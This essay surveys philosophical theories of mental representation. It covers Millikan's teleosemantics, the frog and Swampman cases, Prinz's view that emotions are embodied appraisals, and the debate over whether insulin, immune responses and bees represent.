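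Neander argues that her answer fits vision scientists' view that the brain represents surface features before it represents anything deeper. But the visual system also responds to light. She excludes light by arguing that selection favoured responses to it only as a means of responding to objects, though many critics think this argument fails.

The three answers differ over when the frog's signal is true.

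| What the signal represents | Frog snaps at a pellet | At a fly with no food value | At a hand, after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | False | False | False |
| A flying insect | False | True | False |
| A small dark moving thing | True | True | False |

Paul Pietroski invented a case that favours Neander. The kimu are simple animals, and their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that is caused by red things and makes the kimu approach them. These kimu climb a hill to see the sunrise, and so they escape the snorf. On Millikan's theory, this state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu would approach a red flag even if snorf surrounded it.

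Papineau replies that this seems wrong only to readers who imagine that kimu have general-purpose vision. If the state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, it might well represent redness, since redness would serve all these purposes. But if the state only keeps them away from snorf, he sees nothing odd in its content having to do with snorf.

Bergman suggests that the frog's signal has no single correct content. Theorists disagree about both the right answer and how to reach it, and he thinks the best explanation is that there is no right answer. He compares the signal to a vague word such as "bald". Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but the word is still useful and plainly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, nobody thinks that the frog represents distant helicopters. The serious candidates all lie on one scale, from what the frog can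 detect to what benefits it.

Disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence that a question has no answer. Still, the proposal doesn't undermine Millikan's account of what makes a state a representation, because the frog's state can be a representation even if its content is partly indeterminate. Bergman also argues that human beliefs avoid this indeterminacy because people draw inferences from them. Artiga worries about the many states in human brains below the level of belief, to which cognitive scientists seem to assign definite contents.

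### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, and nobody notices a difference. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. Her double has no ancestors, so selection didn't give any of its parts a function, and on her theory it has no beliefs, hopes or fears.

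If she is right, no description of a body's present state can be sufficient for representation.

1. Suppose that some condition on a body's present state guarantees that it represents something, and that Davidson meets this condition.
2. Swampman is physically identical to Davidson, so he meets it too.
3. Swampman represents nothing.
4. So the condition doesn't guarantee representation.

This argument applies to heart rates, brain maps and every other bodily state, however detailed the description.

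Many people are sure that Swampman would have thoughts and conclude that Millikan's theory is false. Swampman doesn't meet her condition, so the case can't show that the condition is insufficient. But if Swampman had thoughts, that would still be a problem for her theory, because it would suggest that Davidson's history isn't what makes his states represent either.

Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, defends her verdict by asking what could fix the content of Swampman's thoughts. Suppose his thoughts of "his wife" are about Davidson's wife because he would recognise her. He wouldn't recognise her in a good enough disguise, and he would mistake a lookalike from Australia for her. Counting only his actual encounters would include his mistakes along with his successes, and counting all possible encounters would also include those with the lookalike. Millikan argues that we can't count only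 encounters in normal conditions either, because nothing makes any conditions normal for Swampman, who has no species and no past. Davidson, by contrast, learned to recognise his wife in particular conditions.

The argument is strong for thoughts about a particular person but weaker for Swampman's perception of a snake at his feet, because one could try to define normal conditions as those in which acting on the perception keeps him alive. Millikan would reply that nothing in Swampman has the function of keeping him alive, and that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is "as much its function as thinking."

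Millikan adds that human psychology can't cover Swampman. Findings about some people extend to others because humans share a line of descent, and Swampman isn't part of it. Findings about Davidson do extend to Swampman, but only because the two have the same physical make-up.

Neander explains why people are inclined to disagree. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection, so people infer a function from how a thing looks, and this habit misleads them about Swampman, a case that never occurs. Both she and Millikan hold that a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, even if people can imagine one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with water. There couldn't be water without H2O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. The comparison helps only if history is essential to thought as H2O is to water, and critics deny that.

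Papineau concedes more, allowing that Swampman might represent things in the everyday sense. But he says his theory is about the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. He accepts that the theory would be false if a real Swampman turned up. With this reply he can keep the theory, but not the argument against bodily conditions, which requires that Swampman represent nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Schulte's objection that a theory can't reduce representation to selected functions while admitting that representation could exist without them.

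Other philosophers also appeal to functions but rely much less on history than Millikan does. Gualtiero Piccinini bases functions on regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Bence Nanay leaves history out, and says roughly that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this account, from its first beat, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping, and his brain states can represent. But a person's ears would also contribute to fitness if they could detect an approaching heart attack, and detecting heart attacks isn't their function, so Nanay has to limit which possible contributions count.

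Even if functions were defined by their contribution to fitness rather than by history, a description of the body alone wouldn't be enough to identify them. Whether a response to snakes contributes to fitness also depends on whether there are dangerous snakes about.

### The six bodily events

Millikan's theory requires a signal, a producer and a consumer, and the table shows where each event has them.

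| Event | Producer | Consumer | What the signal represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin reddens | None | None | Nothing |
| Pancreas releases insulin | Beta cells | Muscle and fat cells | High blood sugar |
| Pressure sensors fire | Nerve endings in the artery wall | Brainstem circuits that control the heart and blood vessels | High blood pressure |
| Tooth hurts | Nerves and brain areas that produce pain | Systems that control chewing | Damage to that tooth |
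| Heart races at a snake | Adrenal glands | The heart | A need for sudden effort |
| Snake causes a visual state | Visual system | Systems that control movement | A snake |

A doctor can learn something from reddened skin, but selection didn't shape skin and doctors to work together, so the doctor isn't a consumer in Millikan's sense.

Insulin meets all of Millikan's conditions. Selection shaped the cells that release it and the cells that respond to it to work together. Taking up sugar helped animals when their blood contained too much of it, and more insulin corresponds to more sugar in the blood. A diabetes drug that triggers insulin release at the wrong time therefore produces a false signal, and the cells that act on it can make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Insulin also directs cells to take up sugar, and Millikan allows for signals that both describe a condition and direct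 a response.

The theory also gives the artery's pressure sensors a more definite content than Dretske's did. Slowing the heart helped when blood pressure was high, and stretch in the artery wall mattered only because it went with high pressure. So when a finger on the neck sets off the sensors, they misrepresent the pressure. Neander's rule about means seems to give the same result, since the sensors respond to pressure by responding to stretch. Critics object that a theory is too permissive if it says glands and arteries produce representations. Millikan's conditions also don't distinguish mental representations from a beaver's splash.

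Millikan's theory handles the toothache better than Fodor's. Sparing one side of the mouth helped people when a tooth on that side was damaged, so the pain represents that damage, and it is false when a heart attack makes the jaw ache. A newborn's pain has content for the same reason. The newborn doesn't have to learn anything first, because evolution has already shaped its crying and pulling away.

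The visual state is false when a hose causes it. If it only made people jump back, its content might be *danger* and not *snake*. But people also watch snakes, photograph them and warn others about them by name. On Papineau's reasoning about the kimu, the state represents whatever would make all these activities succeed, and that is more likely to be a snake.

When a heart races, it is the consumer of a signal, adrenaline, which Millikan takes to represent that circumstances call for strenuous activity. The signal is true when someone is climbing stairs but false when an eviction notice arrives, because the notice doesn't call for strenuous activity. The extra blood that the racing heart sends to the muscles is not a signal, although one might call the muscles the heart's consumers. The blood helps them by bringing oxygen, not by guiding what they do.

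The brain also registers that the heart is racing, and what this brain state represents depends on what the brain uses it for. If the brain uses it only to steady the heart, the state represents the heart rate. If the state helps get the person away from the snake, it may represent danger, even though three out of four racing hearts occur without danger.

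## Emotions as feelings of the body that represent danger or loss

The philosopher Jesse Prinz based his theory of emotion on the idea that a feeling of the body, such as that of a racing heart, can represent danger. He took the bodily part of the theory from the psychologist William James, who held that fear is just a feeling of the body.

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James argued that perceiving something, such as a bear, changes the body directly, and that the emotion is the feeling of those changes as they occur. Common sense holds instead that we meet the bear, are frightened, and then run. James limited his claim to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, such as fear, rage and grief, and set aside quieter pleasures such as that of solving a problem.

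James's main argument was that if we imagine a strong fear and then take away the feelings of the quick heartbeat, the shallow breath and the weak limbs, only a cool judgment about the situation remains. He also described cases in which the body reacts before any thought of danger. At seven or eight, he stirred a bucket of horse's blood out of curiosity and fainted, though he had never heard that blood makes people faint.

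An obvious objection is that fear is about the snake, while a feeling of the heart seems to be about the heart. An early critic, W. L. Worcester, came close to this objection when he pointed out that a caged bear may excite only curiosity. James (1894) replied in *The Physical Basis of Emotion* that people react to the total situation, including the cage. His reply explains why we fear some bears and not others, but not how a feeling in the chest could be about a bear at all.

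### Prinz's argument

In *Gut Reactions* (2004), Prinz keeps James's view of what an emotion is and adds an account of what it represents. He calls emotions *embodied appraisals*. An appraisal represents a relation between an organism and its surroundings that bears on the organism's well-being. Prinz takes his list of these relations from the psychologist Richard Lazarus: danger for fear, offence for anger, loss for sadness.

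The theory depends on a distinction between registering and representing, which Pineda (2015) sets out in *Emotions, Appraisals, and Embodied Appraisals*. A mental state *registers* whatever reliably causes it. It *represents* what it has the function of carrying information about, or, in Prinz's phrase, what it is "set up to be set off by". Evolution or learning gives the state this function, as in Dretske's theory.

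1. An emotion is a feeling of a pattern of bodily changes, and that pattern reliably causes it.
2. A mental state represents what evolution or learning set it up to detect.
3. Each basic emotion has its own bodily pattern, which one kind of concern, such as danger or loss, reliably brings about.
4. Evolution set up the feeling of fear to detect danger, not to detect the bodily pattern.
5. So fear registers the bodily pattern but represents danger.

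Prinz compares this with the way people recognise dogs. He supposes that having a certain genome makes an animal a dog. People can't see a genome, so they go by fur, four legs and barking. Prinz calls these features the *nominal content* of the concept and the genome its *real content*. In fear, the bodily changes are the nominal content and danger is the real content. This distinction allows for error, as when a hose makes someone's heart race and the feeling registers the heart correctly but misrepresents the hose as a danger.

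Herzberg (2019), in *Can Emotional Feelings Represent Significant Relations?*, uses the comparison to argue against Prinz that if nobody sees the genome, nobody feels the danger either. Herzberg adds that perceiving a relation requires perceiving at least one of the things related, and feeling a flutter in the chest isn't perceiving the snake. These points count against Prinz's further claim that emotions are *perceptions* of danger. They are weaker objections to the claim that emotions represent danger, since a name can represent a person without anyone perceiving that person.

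### Is fear a feeling of the body?

Prinz supports the first premise with two kinds of evidence beyond James's subtraction. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux found that a rough signal of something snake-like can reach the amygdala and start the bodily response before the visual cortex has finished processing the image. This is why people step back from a coiled hose before they recognise it. Drugs and posed facial expressions also seem to change emotions by changing the body. But Cochrane (2017), in *The Double Intentionality of Emotional Experience*, notes that an attempt to replicate one of the original facial-expression experiments failed, though he thinks other data still support the effect.

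Cochrane takes a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Goldie. A driver sees a car coming at him on the wrong side of the road and swerves skilfully out of its way. He notices his cold sweat and pounding heart only afterwards. Cochrane argues that the driver was afraid throughout, but that at the time he felt the danger and not his body. A follower of James can reply that the driver felt his body without attending to it. Cochrane therefore supposes that the driver can't feel his bodily responses at all, and still judges him to be afraid. This judgment is hard to check because nobody has observed such a driver.

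Studies of people with spinal injuries come closer to testing whether emotion requires bodily feeling. In a discussion beneath Hufendiek's *Embodied Action-Oriented Emotions* (2016), Julian Kiverstein mentions a 1966 study in which patients reported weaker emotions, except sadness, and a 1988 study in which patients reported intense ones. The vagus nerve still carries signals from these patients' organs to the brain, so neither study shows what emotion would be like with no bodily feeling. Prinz's conclusion about what emotions represent doesn't depend on the answer, because even if bodily feeling were only one part of fear, that part could still represent danger.

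### A pattern for each emotion

Only 25 of the 100 racing hearts in the earlier example came with danger, so Prinz needs a more distinctive pattern, which might include breathing, muscle tension, hormones and the face. Suppose the full pattern occurs in 22 of the 25 frights, 2 of the 60 bouts of exercise and 1 of the 15 episodes due to caffeine. Danger is then present in 22 of the 25 cases where the pattern occurs, or 88%, and the other three are false alarms.

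Researchers disagree about whether each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern. Hufendiek thinks the evidence makes it very plausible that most emotions have typical patterns, such as a faster heartbeat in fear, changes in the gut in disgust and an upright posture in pride. But she adds that arousal varies with a person's health and situation, which makes results hard to compare and leaves it unclear whether arousal alone can identify an emotion. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, cites work by McGinley and Friedman (2017) indicating that the results also depend on how experimenters induce the emotion. So the evidence favours the view that emotions have typical bodily patterns over the view that each has a fixed one.

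The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives an example of the difficulty in *William James's theory of emotion*, where she recalls mistaking the first symptoms of flu for attraction to the man she was having coffee with. Bae (2026) agrees with Prinz that emotions represent things like danger and loss, but thinks Prinz provides no adequate mechanism for how they do so. On Bae's account, the brain uses emotion concepts to predict and combine signals from inside and outside the body, and these concepts help determine what an emotion represents. If Bae is right, the bodily pattern doesn't have to single out danger, but it also doesn't determine what the emotion represents.

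Prinz could relax the third premise by following Millikan, who holds that a signal can represent eagles even if most of its occurrences are false alarms. A bodily pattern could then represent danger even if it often occurred without any. This wouldn't help if fear and anger sometimes produced the same pattern, because something other than the bodily feeling would have to make one episode represent danger and the other an offence.

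### Why danger and not the heartbeat?

Prinz defends the fourth premise by appealing to what fear is useful for. He argues that detecting danger would help us survive, whereas detecting changes in our blood vessels would not. He adds that it makes sense to run from danger, but very little sense to run because our heart is beating fast.

Keeping track of the body is useful even in an emergency. Cochrane suggests that feeling one's own strength helps a person judge whether they can withstand a blow, or whether to freeze instead of fleeing. Pineda's earlier paper, *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?*, considers the similar idea that evolution favoured emotions because monitoring the body makes behaviour more flexible. Prinz can't accept this as the full explanation, because the feeling would then represent the body.

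Pineda thinks there is a more basic difficulty. Evolution selects a trait for its effects, not its causes, so if fear has the function of detecting danger, it must have helped animals respond to danger. The racing heart makes running possible. Yet on James's view the heart races *before* the person is afraid, and causes the fear. So the body would prepare for danger before the person had any state that represented it, and fear would come too late to cause the preparation that was supposed to make it useful.

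A defender could say that the feeling of fear has a function connected with danger, because it might keep someone running after the first jump or teach them to avoid the place. But something in the brain must already have responded to the snake to speed up the heart, and on Millikan's theory this earlier signal is a good candidate for representing danger too. The feeling would then be a second representation of danger, made from the effects of the first.

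Herzberg doubts that the feeling's usefulness shows that it represents anything. He draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge, who reserves perception for systems with constancy mechanisms. A salmon finds its way back to its stream by comparing the chemicals that reach different parts of its sensory surfaces. Burge argues that this comparison explains the fish's behaviour without assuming that the fish has any state that can be accurate or inaccurate. A feeling of fear could likewise help people cope with danger by moving them to act, without representing the danger. Herzberg allows that the emotional system might contain a constancy mechanism for danger, but says Prinz offers no evidence of one.

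### Fatigue and breathlessness

Breathlessness, like fear, has causes in the world and is useful. When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, a person feels short of air and stops running or leaves a smoky room. Anyone who says on these grounds that fear represents danger needs to explain why breathlessness doesn't represent smoke.

Prinz could answer that the function of breathlessness is to detect a need for air, which is a condition of the body whether a steep hill or a fire caused it. Similarly, a heavy load, a sleepless night and an illness have little in common except that they leave a body in need of rest, so fatigue represents that need. This is plausible, but snakes, heights and shadows at night also have little in common, so someone could say just as plausibly that fear detects a body's need for sudden effort.

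Worcester raised a related objection to James, that people shiver from cold without feeling frightened. James replied that shivering is only part of the bodily pattern of fear, which also involves the inner organs. This would explain why breathlessness isn't fear, but it wouldn't explain why breathlessness isn't about the world.

Cochrane offers three rough marks of an emotional feeling: it gives a sense of what one can do in one's surroundings, seems to involve the whole person, and interrupts the ordinary routine. Hunger usually lacks these marks, but breathlessness in a burning building seems to have all three, and Cochrane concedes that the boundary is vague. He therefore adds that the person must apply an emotion concept to the feeling, and that their body must be in the condition typical of that emotion. The second requirement allows for mistakes, as when the mother in *Oranges Are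 Not the Only Fruit* takes a stomach ulcer for love. But applying a concept is already a way of representing something, so the first requirement can't be part of a naturalistic condition for representation.

### Exams, horror films and arbitrary beeps

Pineda's second concern is about fears that evolution didn't provide for, such as the fear of exams. Prinz suggests that children first feel fear in the dark or near snakes and come to think "I'm in danger" when they do. Through repetition, the thought becomes able to cause the fear, so having that thought about an exam can make them afraid. Pineda doubts that experience with a few such different things could give anyone a concept of danger that also covers guns and exams. Another problem for Prinz is that the bodily feeling isn't needed to represent the exam as dangerous, because a thought has already done so before the student's heart speeds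 up.

Pineda's third concern is about motivation. Prinz adds a *valence marker* to each emotion, an inner command amounting to "more of this" or "less of this". Because the marker and the appraisal are separate states, the theory allows that people could regularly welcome the feeling of danger, as some do at horror films. Evolution might have linked them, but Pineda thinks each negative emotion would need its own link, since these emotions involve very different bodily patterns. He doesn't consider any of his three concerns decisive.

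Ballard raises a different worry, about how feelings are linked to values. Prinz compared emotions to a device that beeps when police radar is nearby. The beep represents radar because radar reliably causes it and the device's makers set it up for that purpose. If they had set it up differently, the same beep could have represented the *absence* of radar. Ballard argues that the link between a feeling and the value it represents isn't arbitrary in this way. It would be very strange for a creature to represent beauty with a feeling of disgust, even if that feeling had the right function.

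One reply is that fear suits danger because it moves us to escape. Ballard answers that we can have a feeling without the motive, since a reader may pity Anna Karenina without being moved to help her. He sees more promise in treating emotions as icons, whose felt character would help to determine their content. Another reply is to accept the arbitrariness, since the word "snake" represents snakes without having any natural connection with them. This is enough to defend Prinz's condition as sufficient, but it doesn't explain the strangeness of the disgust. Prinz later became less comfortable with such theories. In a passage that Ballard quotes, Shargel and Prinz (2017) complain that if content depends only on what a state covaries with, it is irrelevant that emotions are bodily.

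### Two objects, the body and the situation

For Prinz, the object of fear is danger, not the heart. Cochrane thinks an ordinary emotional experience has both objects, because awareness of the situation and the feeling of the body each have their own content. As evidence, he points out that either can occur without the other. The driver is aware of the danger without feeling his body. In the opposite case, someone loses a parking space, runs out of coffee, has a computer crash and mislays a wallet. They deal with each problem and forget it, but go home with a bodily feeling of frustration that isn't about any of those problems.

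Awareness of the body and awareness of danger or loss can occur together and remain distinct. When an automated call from his bank told Cochrane that someone had emptied his account of several thousand pounds, he could attend to his tense muscles and raised heart rate separately from the threat to his money. Prinz compares feeling danger through the body with seeing colour through activity in the retina. But people notice their hearts when they are afraid, though they don't notice their retinas when they see red.

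On Cochrane's view, the bodily feeling represents what the body is ready and able to do, for example that it is less able to control what happens. This fits the role the feeling may play in deciding whether to freeze or flee. The view also removes the need to choose whether the heart or the snake is represented, as long as different states, or different functions of one state, account for the two contents.

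### Adding direction or dropping content

Hufendiek keeps the claim that emotions represent, but adds that they also direct action. In her account, anger represents an *offence-to-fight*, which both describes the situation and directs a response. Emotions represent *affordances*, the possibilities for action that a creature's surroundings offer it. She also treats the rise in blood pressure and the tensing of muscles as parts of the emotion, not merely its causes. Her account eases two of Pineda's concerns, because the preparation for action no longer comes before the emotion, and the emotion doesn't need a separate marker to motivate action.

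A commenter named Ken objects that the evidence shows only that the body *influences* emotions. If a changing heartbeat were part of fear, he argues, removing the heart and keeping the person alive on a machine should abolish the fear, not just weaken it. Hufendiek replies that an emotion is a pattern of elements, no single one of which is necessary. This answers the objection about the heart, but it makes her claim harder to test. Belonging to the pattern also doesn't make the heartbeat a signal in Millikan's sense.

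Hutto makes the opposite change in *Truly Enactive Emotion*. He accepts that evolution directs fear at dangers, but denies that this gives fear content that could be true or false. Reliable causes, typical effects and a history of selection explain why a creature responds to certain things, but Hutto thinks they don't give any state the function of presenting things as being a certain way. He calls this theory *teleosemiotics* and thinks it loses nothing important.

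Hutto's view changes how mistakes are described. When a hose frightens someone, he can say that the kind of thing the response evolved to deal with was absent, but not that the fear was false. This may be enough to describe a jump backwards. A person who later says "I was wrong, it wasn't dangerous" is correcting something with content. Hutto can attribute that content to a belief, since he denies content only to basic responses.

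The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe objects that a theory that applies equally well to a smoke alarm can't explain human emotion. He notes that, by Prinz's standard, a widening pupil is about dim light. Hutto answers that people differ from alarms in what they respond to and how. That answer distinguishes fear from an alarm, but it relies on the details of the response, so the general theory still doesn't explain what is special about fear.

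### One feeling, several functions

Prinz's condition gives the same result as Dretske's for most of the six bodily events, though on Prinz's account the visual state registers the look of a snake and represents the snake. The artery's pressure sensors detect what they evolved to detect, so only the word "mental" in the second premise excludes them. The feeling of a racing heart represents different things depending on the feeling's function.

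| Function of the feeling | A snake makes the heart race | A hose makes the heart race | Stairs make the heart race | A snake appears and the brain only simulates a racing heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To detect a fast heartbeat | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| To detect danger | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| To detect a need for sudden effort | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

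Members of two species could feel exactly the same flutter when their hearts race. In one species, the flutter might have helped ancestors survive by keeping them running from predators, and in the other by making climbers slow down before they collapsed. By Prinz's premises, the flutter would then represent danger in the first species and overexertion in the second. A ringing in the ears would represent danger just as well if it had the first species' history. A bodily feeling can therefore represent something beyond the body, but what it represents depends on its function rather than on how it feels.

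## Where representing ends and mere responding begins

Functions may explain how a flutter in the chest could represent danger, but many other things in the body have functions too. Millikan's theory counts insulin and the firing of pressure sensors in the arteries as representations. It seems to count vasopressin as well, a hormone the brain releases when the blood becomes too concentrated, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Dretske's magnetic bacteria also qualify, as does the Venus flytrap, a plant that shuts its leaves when an insect touches the hairs inside them. Many philosophers conclude that these theories count too many things as representations, but *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga, 2016) argues that many such simple states do represent.

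The philosopher Patrick Butlin illustrates the worry with a flintlock pistol. Pulling the trigger strikes a flint against steel, and the resulting spark ignites the powder. The spark has a producer, whose function is to make a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and a consumer, whose function is to explode when a spark arrives. Yet nobody would say that the spark represents the trigger pull to the powder. Millikan could exclude the pistol because people, not evolution, gave its parts their functions. That reply doesn't work for vasopressin, which seems to act on the kidneys much as the spark acts on the powder.

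### Burge's argument

The philosopher Tyler Burge made an influential case against such theories in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). His argument can be set out in five steps, based on Artiga's reconstruction.

1. A state is a representation only if treating it as one helps to explain something.
2. Theories that rest on correlation and function count states of bacteria and plants as representations.
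3. We can explain everything those states do by citing what they respond to, what their functions are and which conditions are normal for them.
4. Adding that the states are true or false explains nothing further.
5. So the states are not representations, and the theories are wrong to count them.

Anyone who knows that the magnetosomes in Dretske's bacterium follow the local magnetic field can predict where it will swim near a bar magnet and explain why it dies. Saying that the bacterium misrepresented the location of safe water adds no prediction. Michael Rescorla, another critic whom Artiga quotes, calls such talk "an explanatory flourish."

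*representing plants* (2017) applies the same reasoning to botany. A sink valve's job is to open when someone turns the knob, but the open valve doesn't represent a turned knob, even though a plumber could use it as evidence of one. Botanists likewise seem to have little need to suppose that plants represent their surroundings.

We could also describe every step from light to movement in human vision without mentioning content, and the argument would prove too much if it ruled out representation there. Burge therefore needs to say what content explains in the person that it doesn't explain in the bacterium. So does any theorist who wants to keep functions in a theory of representation but deny that the bacterium represents.

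### Ramsey's demand for a job description

Burge asks what we gain by calling a state a representation, while Ramsey asks what the state does that makes it one. Ramsey calls his question the *job description challenge* in *Demands on a representational theory*. A biologist who claims that an organ contains a pump, but explains that the pump works by absorbing a certain chemical, has described a sponge. Similarly, someone who claims that a brain state represents, but describes only what causes it and what it causes, has described a relay.

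Saying where a state's content comes from doesn't explain how the state works as a representation. A compass needle has content about north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it works as a representation because a walker reads it to find the way. There is no such person inside the brain. Ramsey thinks Millikan's appeal to consumers inside a cognitive system leaves it partly unexplained how inner states are read. He thinks Dretske does explain this, but in terms that no longer describe representing.

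*Representation Re-construed* reports Ramsey's objection that if reliable causation were enough for representation, rust would represent water and oxygen, and a gun's firing pin would represent the position of the trigger. He considers such results absurd. He also doubts that cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges represent them, although neuroscientists routinely say they do.

*Representation Re-construed* defends the neuroscientists by pointing out that they apply the word "representation" only to mechanisms that produce behaviour in things they see as organisms with goals of their own, which rules out guns. A frog fits this description easily, but a robot that wanders around a laboratory collecting drink cans fits it less well. The proposal also seems to leave out insulin, since keeping blood sugar steady isn't behaviour in the ordinary sense. It may well describe how scientists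 use the word, but it can't explain underived meaning, because seeing a frog as an organism is already a state with content.

### An immune attack on the wrong target

The immune system is a harder case for Burge and Ramsey than vasopressin, because it seems to make mistakes. Its cells carry receptors that fit particular molecular shapes. When a receptor binds to a matching shape on a microbe, the cell multiplies, and its descendants help to destroy whatever carries that shape. This response evolved because it protects the body from infection. But in type 1 diabetes, immune cells destroy the beta cells that make insulin.

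In 1984 Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued that some immune processes call for explanations that attribute intentional states to the immune system. They thought this would strengthen the scientific credentials of psychology, which also uses such states to explain what people do. *How Not to Explain the Errors of the Immune System* replies that immunology does not use or need such explanations.

Rheumatic fever is a good test of the disagreement. After a streptococcal throat infection, some people's immune systems attack their hearts because molecules in heart tissue resemble molecules on the bacterium. An antibody that binds to the heart is doing what antibodies normally do, binding to a shape that fits. In that respect, the attack is more like a person mistaking a fox for a dog than a mechanical failure such as a blocked drain.

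But we can also describe the attack as a response that occurred in circumstances unlike those in which it helped past animals. This description implies neither a broken part nor a false representation. The function of sneezing, for example, is to clear the nose, but some people sneeze when they step into bright sunlight. Nobody would call those sneezes false, even though they clear nothing.

The antibody misrepresents only if it represents streptococcus and not merely a molecular shape, because the heart tissue really has that shape. Millikan's theory favours streptococcus, because the antibody helped by binding to the bacterium. But the attack spreads to the heart because the two molecules are alike, and the body attacks that shape because of selection. It is hard to find anything else about the disease that the false content would explain.

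Which of the immune system's attacks count as mistakes also depends on its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Immunology* describes an older view, that immunity defends the organism, and a newer rival, that it establishes and maintains the organism's identity. Suppose a patient's immune system rejects a transplanted kidney. This is a mistake if the system's function is to defend the body against dangerous things, because the kidney is harmless, but arguably not if its function is to maintain the organism's identity.

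An attack on the wrong target therefore doesn't show that the immune system represents anything. Anyone who counts a person's mistake about a hose as misrepresentation, but not a sneeze in the sun, needs a condition that separates the two cases.

### Constancy mechanisms

Burge uses perceptual constancy to distinguish representing from merely responding, and Schulte builds the same idea into a theory based on function. On Schulte's account, a perceptual state represents a condition in the animal's surroundings only if the process that produces it can detect that condition through a range of stimuli. Schulte's toad, whose visual cells track the size of its prey, meets this requirement. Constancy helped to settle what the toad's state represents, and it also explains why the state represents anything.

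The condition rests on a distinction between two kinds of explanation, which Artiga illustrates with Barcelona's victory in the 2015 Champions League. One explanation lists the passes, the fouls and Luis Suárez's goal. Another cites the team's control of the midfield, and so also covers the case where Suárez missed, because someone else would probably have scored. The piping plover, a shorebird that draws predators away from its chicks with a display, calls for the second kind of explanation. The bird would have put on the same display if the predator had come from another side or in another light, so an explanation that cites the predator covers cases that one citing the actual pattern of light would miss.

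The condition excludes the magnetosome, which responds only to the local magnetic field. It also excludes vasopressin, if we assume for simplicity that only one kind of stimulus releases it. According to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Schulte follows here, it excludes the state that makes some ants clear away their dead. These ants respond to certain chemicals on the corpse. When experimenters put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile.

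Butlin's counterexample is a honeybee that smells chrysanthemum in the hive and flies to a place where chrysanthemums grow. The bee presumably detects the scent in only one way, when a certain mixture of chemicals reaches its antennae. But where it flies depends on its memory of where the plants are, and rewards can change its response. If any state of an insect is a representation, one that guides behavior in this way seems a good candidate. Burge could deny that it is one, since he holds that states of smell usually aren't representations, but he would then have to say that the bee remembers a place without representing the scent that reminded it of that place.

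Artiga offers another counterexample, from work suggesting that five-month-old babies have an innate representation of spiders. A few fixed features, such as curved legs and a small body, trigger it. This example is weaker, because a baby can presumably recognise those features at different distances and angles, which already requires some constancy.

Neither the bee nor the baby shows that constancy is insufficient for representation. A counterexample would have to meet the condition and represent nothing, and insulin release comes close. Besides sugar in the blood, it responds to other stimuli that are signs of arriving sugar. The taste of food causes a small release before any sugar has been absorbed, and gut hormones increase the release during a meal. A defender can reply that a true constancy mechanism uses one sign to correct another, as vision uses distance to correct for apparent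 size, rather than merely pooling them. That reply excludes the pancreas, but it means constancy requires more than a response to a range of stimuli.

### A consumer with separate mechanisms

Butlin thinks the difference lies in how an organism uses a state. In the bee, one process makes flying possible and another ensures that the bee flies when there is a reason to. Releasing vasopressin, by contrast, is just how the body gets the kidney to retain water. On this view, a representation helps to coordinate behaviour with conditions that make it appropriate, and its role is clearest when this coordination is separate from producing the behaviour.

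He considers two simpler conditions and rejects both as too weak. One requires that the consumer be able to respond to the same signal in more than one way. The silk tree folds its leaves at night when a chemical called leaf-closing factor acts on a joint at the base of each leaf. If the tree also made a chemical that blocked this effect, the joint would sometimes fold and sometimes not when the factor was present, but it would be no more active a consumer than before. The other requires that something besides the signal be able to produce the same behaviour. Another hormone with the same effect as vasopressin would meet this condition, but neither hormone would be any more like a representation.

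The condition he prefers compares two mechanisms:

- the *sensitive mechanism*, which is the narrowest one whose function includes acting differently when the signal is present;
- the *generative mechanism*, which is the narrowest one whose function is to produce the behaviour.

The signal meets the condition if, for at least one behaviour it causes, neither the sensitive mechanism nor the generative mechanism is part of the other. In the silk tree, leaf-closing factor acts on channels that let potassium through the walls of cells in the joint. Water follows the potassium, the cells change size, and the joint bends. The signal fails the condition because the channels are the sensitive mechanism and they are part of the joint, which is the generative mechanism. An ant that smells an alarm signal and rushes towards its source meets the condition. The system that registers the smell is separate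 from the one that moves the legs. We can tell because ants also run for many other reasons.

Butlin acknowledges that, in brains, whether the condition is met can depend on where we say the behaviour begins. Some activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, seems to represent how rewarding an outcome would be, and other areas use it to work out the value of each available action. If the behaviour is this calculation, the same mechanism may both register the signal and produce the result, in which case the condition fails. If the behaviour is the person's final movement, the condition is met.

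Insulin raises the opposite problem, because it seems to qualify as a representation by Butlin's test, which is the kind of result he wanted to avoid with vasopressin. Insulin binds to a receptor on a muscle cell, and the cell then moves sugar transporters to its surface. But exercise also brings these transporters to the surface without insulin, so the machinery that takes up sugar can work without the receptor, just as an ant's legs can work without the alarm signal. Butlin could answer that taking up sugar isn't behaviour, but he uses the word broadly enough to cover what kidneys and leaves do.

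### Outcomes reached from different starting points

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, looks at what the whole system achieves. The outcome must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it across a range of inputs and external conditions. Evolution, learning or the organism's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, unless a designer intended it. States inside the system can then have content because their correlations with things outside help to explain how the system produces that outcome.

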